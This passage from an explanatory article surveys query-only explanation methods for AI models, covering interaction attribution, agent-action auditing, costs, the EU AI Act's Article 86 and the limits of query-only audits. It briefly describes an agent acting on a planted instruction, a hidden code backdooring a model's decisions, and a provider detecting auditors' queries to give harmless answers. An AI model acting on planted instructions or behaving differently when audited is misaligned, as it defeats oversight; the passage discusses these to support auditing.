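| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | Text only | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | Probabilities | 61.2 | 59.4 |

MExGen led in every row, but by much less in the two rows with text-only access. Rows that use different measures of change can't be compared directly.

In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on the model's own probabilities. The study concludes that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss, but the survey is weak support for this because participants can't see what a model relies on. In the automated tests, explanations based on probabilities held up best when the measure of change varied, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using probabilities whenever they are available.

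### Facts that matter only together

Some questions require combining facts from two documents, and a weighted sum can't show that the model needed both. Interaction scores can show this, but a prompt of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three. *SPEX* (2025) makes searching for interactions feasible by assuming that only a few of them matter.

It rewrites the model's output as a Fourier transform over masks, with one coefficient for every possible group of parts. The goldfish classifier has eight, which are easy to calculate:

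| Group | Size of the coefficient |
|---|---|
| No regions (the average output) | 0.40 |
| Head | 0.30 |
| Tail | 0.10 |
| Bowl | 0.05 |
| Head and tail | 0.10 |
| The other three groups | 0 |

Five numbers reproduce all eight outputs exactly, and the coefficient for head and tail shows that they interact. With 1,000 parts there are $2^{1000}$ coefficients, but if nearly all are close to zero, an explainer only has to find the large ones. SPEX finds them with structured masks and a decoding algorithm from communications engineering, where receivers use such algorithms to reconstruct messages from noisy signals.

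Earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 input parts, according to *SPEX*. SPEX handles about 1,000, and for long inputs it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score parts one by one. It also worked on GPT-4o mini, a closed model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) trains decision trees on the model's outputs for masked prompts and reads the interactions from them. It needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for similar accuracy. This saving matters more than a small gain in accuracy would when a provider charges for every query.

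There is less evidence that these interactions are correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, SPEX's results agreed with the passages people had marked as relevant. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that people marked a flat list of words, while SPEX returns combinations, so the comparison can't confirm the combinations. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

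### Tracing an agent's action

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by cancelling a customer's flight. An auditor may want to know which earlier message or rule led to the cancellation, but rerunning a long conversation with parts deleted takes many queries. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (September 2026), Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues instead have small open models of two to three billion weights read the conversation, which requires no queries to the agent.

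The auditor asks a specific question, such as which policy justified the action or where a booking number came from. The method writes an alternative action that leaves out the part the auditor asked about, then measures how much higher a small model scores the real action than the alternative. The gradient of this difference shows which earlier messages affect it most, and messages related to the auditor's question get more weight. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 64 forward passes for ContextCite in the same tests. Three small models rank the messages, and if their first choices differ, another language model decides.

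This system identified the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that Liu and colleagues prompted to read the conversation and answer directly, scored 60.4%. The system took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 10.5 for the fastest large model.

The gradients come from models other than the one that acted, and the correct answers are labels that a language model proposed and people checked. The score measures agreement with a sensible reading of the conversation, much as scoring a saliency map against hand-drawn boxes measures whether it finds the object. It doesn't test the model that acted. In one comparison, gradients from some of the small models found the labelled source more reliably than the acting model's own gradients did. If an agent cancelled a flight because of a planted instruction, but company policy also allowed the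 cancellation, the method could well attribute the cancellation to the policy.

Liu and colleagues state that they trace the visible history of an action, not its causes inside the acting model. Their ranking is still useful as a list of possible causes to test. The auditor can delete the top-ranked message, rerun the agent a few times from the same point, and see whether the agent still cancels the flight.

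### What does one explanation of a long prompt cost?

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 at \$3 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens, so a 20,000-token prompt with a 200-token reply costs 6.3 cents. Suppose the prompt has 800 sentences in 80 paragraphs. An explainer that deletes a random half of the text sends 10,000 tokens per query, while one that deletes a few parts at a time sends nearly all 20,000.

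| Method | Queries | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves, small budget | 32 | \$1.06 |
| Random halves, large budget | 256 | \$8.45 |
| Few deletions, ten queries per paragraph | 800 | About \$50 |
| Few deletions, ten queries per sentence | 8,000 | About \$500 |

These costs are proportional to the price. The cheapest row is probably too optimistic for a prompt this long. By Karakaya and Ercetin's calculation, finding the five important sentences out of 800 takes 41 bits, so each of the 32 queries would have to provide 1.3 bits. Discounts for repeated text won't help much, because they usually apply only up to the first change in the prompt.

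Paying \$1 or even \$50 for an explanation is a small expense when investigating a serious error, but far too much for every reply from a busy service. A trained explainer could lower the cost per reply, but the user would first have to pay for its training data.

### Rate limits, rounded scores and silent updates

A provider's rate limit can matter more than its price. At 60 queries a minute, ContextCite's 32 queries take about half a minute, but 8,000 RISE masks take more than two hours. Such a limit also reduces the speed disadvantage of methods that choose each query from the previous answers, because other methods can't send their queries in large batches either.

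Rounding does the most damage to methods that make small changes to the input. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimals, a change from 0.9721 to 0.9733 disappears, and an estimated gradient is often zero. Rounding affects random masks less because their outputs vary widely, so the rounding errors mostly cancel in the average. If a service lists only its five most likely classes, the probability of a class that drops off the list is unknown, and recording it as zero exaggerates the effect of the mask.

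A provider may also replace the model while an explanation is running. If an occlusion explainer moves its grey square from the top of the image to the bottom, an update halfway through could make the lower half look more important than the upper half. Testing the positions in random order turns this false pattern into noise, which is less misleading. The user can also send the original image at the start, in the middle and at the end, which adds only two queries. If a deterministic classifier returns the same output all three times, an update during the run is unlikely.

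### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer may have only query access to the system.

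The right in Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or grading exams, but not those for critical infrastructure. Most diagnostic products for pathology are high-risk under a different annex because they are medical devices, so the right doesn't normally apply to them. The right also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so its own starting date is open to argument. A deployer would be unwise to assume it has until the end of 2027 to comply.

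A saliency map alone is unlikely to meet the requirement. If a company rejects an applicant after a system scores her CV, a map could highlight the lines that lowered her score, but it wouldn't show whether a recruiter read the CV, what score she needed, or what else counted. The company, as the deployer, has to explain those points in words. The map could help explain the main elements of the decision if the company followed the score closely and checked the highlighted lines by changing them and querying the system again. Without that check, the map could give her a clear but wrong explanation.

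### Is query access enough for an audit?

One argument for query access is that it tests the whole product as people encounter it, including any filters the provider has added around the model. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that masking is also more intuitive than tracing a score back through a network, because it measures an effect directly and needs no rules for dividing the score among neurons. In the fairness task of Goyal and colleagues, more queries were more useful than deeper access.

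Casper and colleagues argue in their paper on AI audits that an auditor who can only query a system can't study its parts separately, may get misleading results, and learns little about how to fix a failure. They also consider query-only explanations unreliable. With access to the internals, an auditor can use gradients, rather than trial and error, to search for harmful inputs, and can retrain a model to reveal abilities hidden by its safety training. Providers worry about leaks, but an auditor could work on the provider's premises or through an interface that returns gradients without revealing the weights.

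Much of the disagreement depends on what the audit has to establish. With a suitable fill, an auditor can show in a few queries that a classifier relies on snow, but can't prove that it has no other shortcut. If a hidden five-digit code changed a model's decisions, an auditor who knew the code's length and where to put it might still need up to 100,000 queries to find it. Access to the weights would allow more ways of searching, but wouldn't guarantee finding the code.

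A dishonest provider that recognises an auditor's masked images can return harmless answers to them. Sending the queries through ordinary customer accounts makes them harder to recognise, but the auditor may still need access to the provider's systems to confirm that customers use the audited model.
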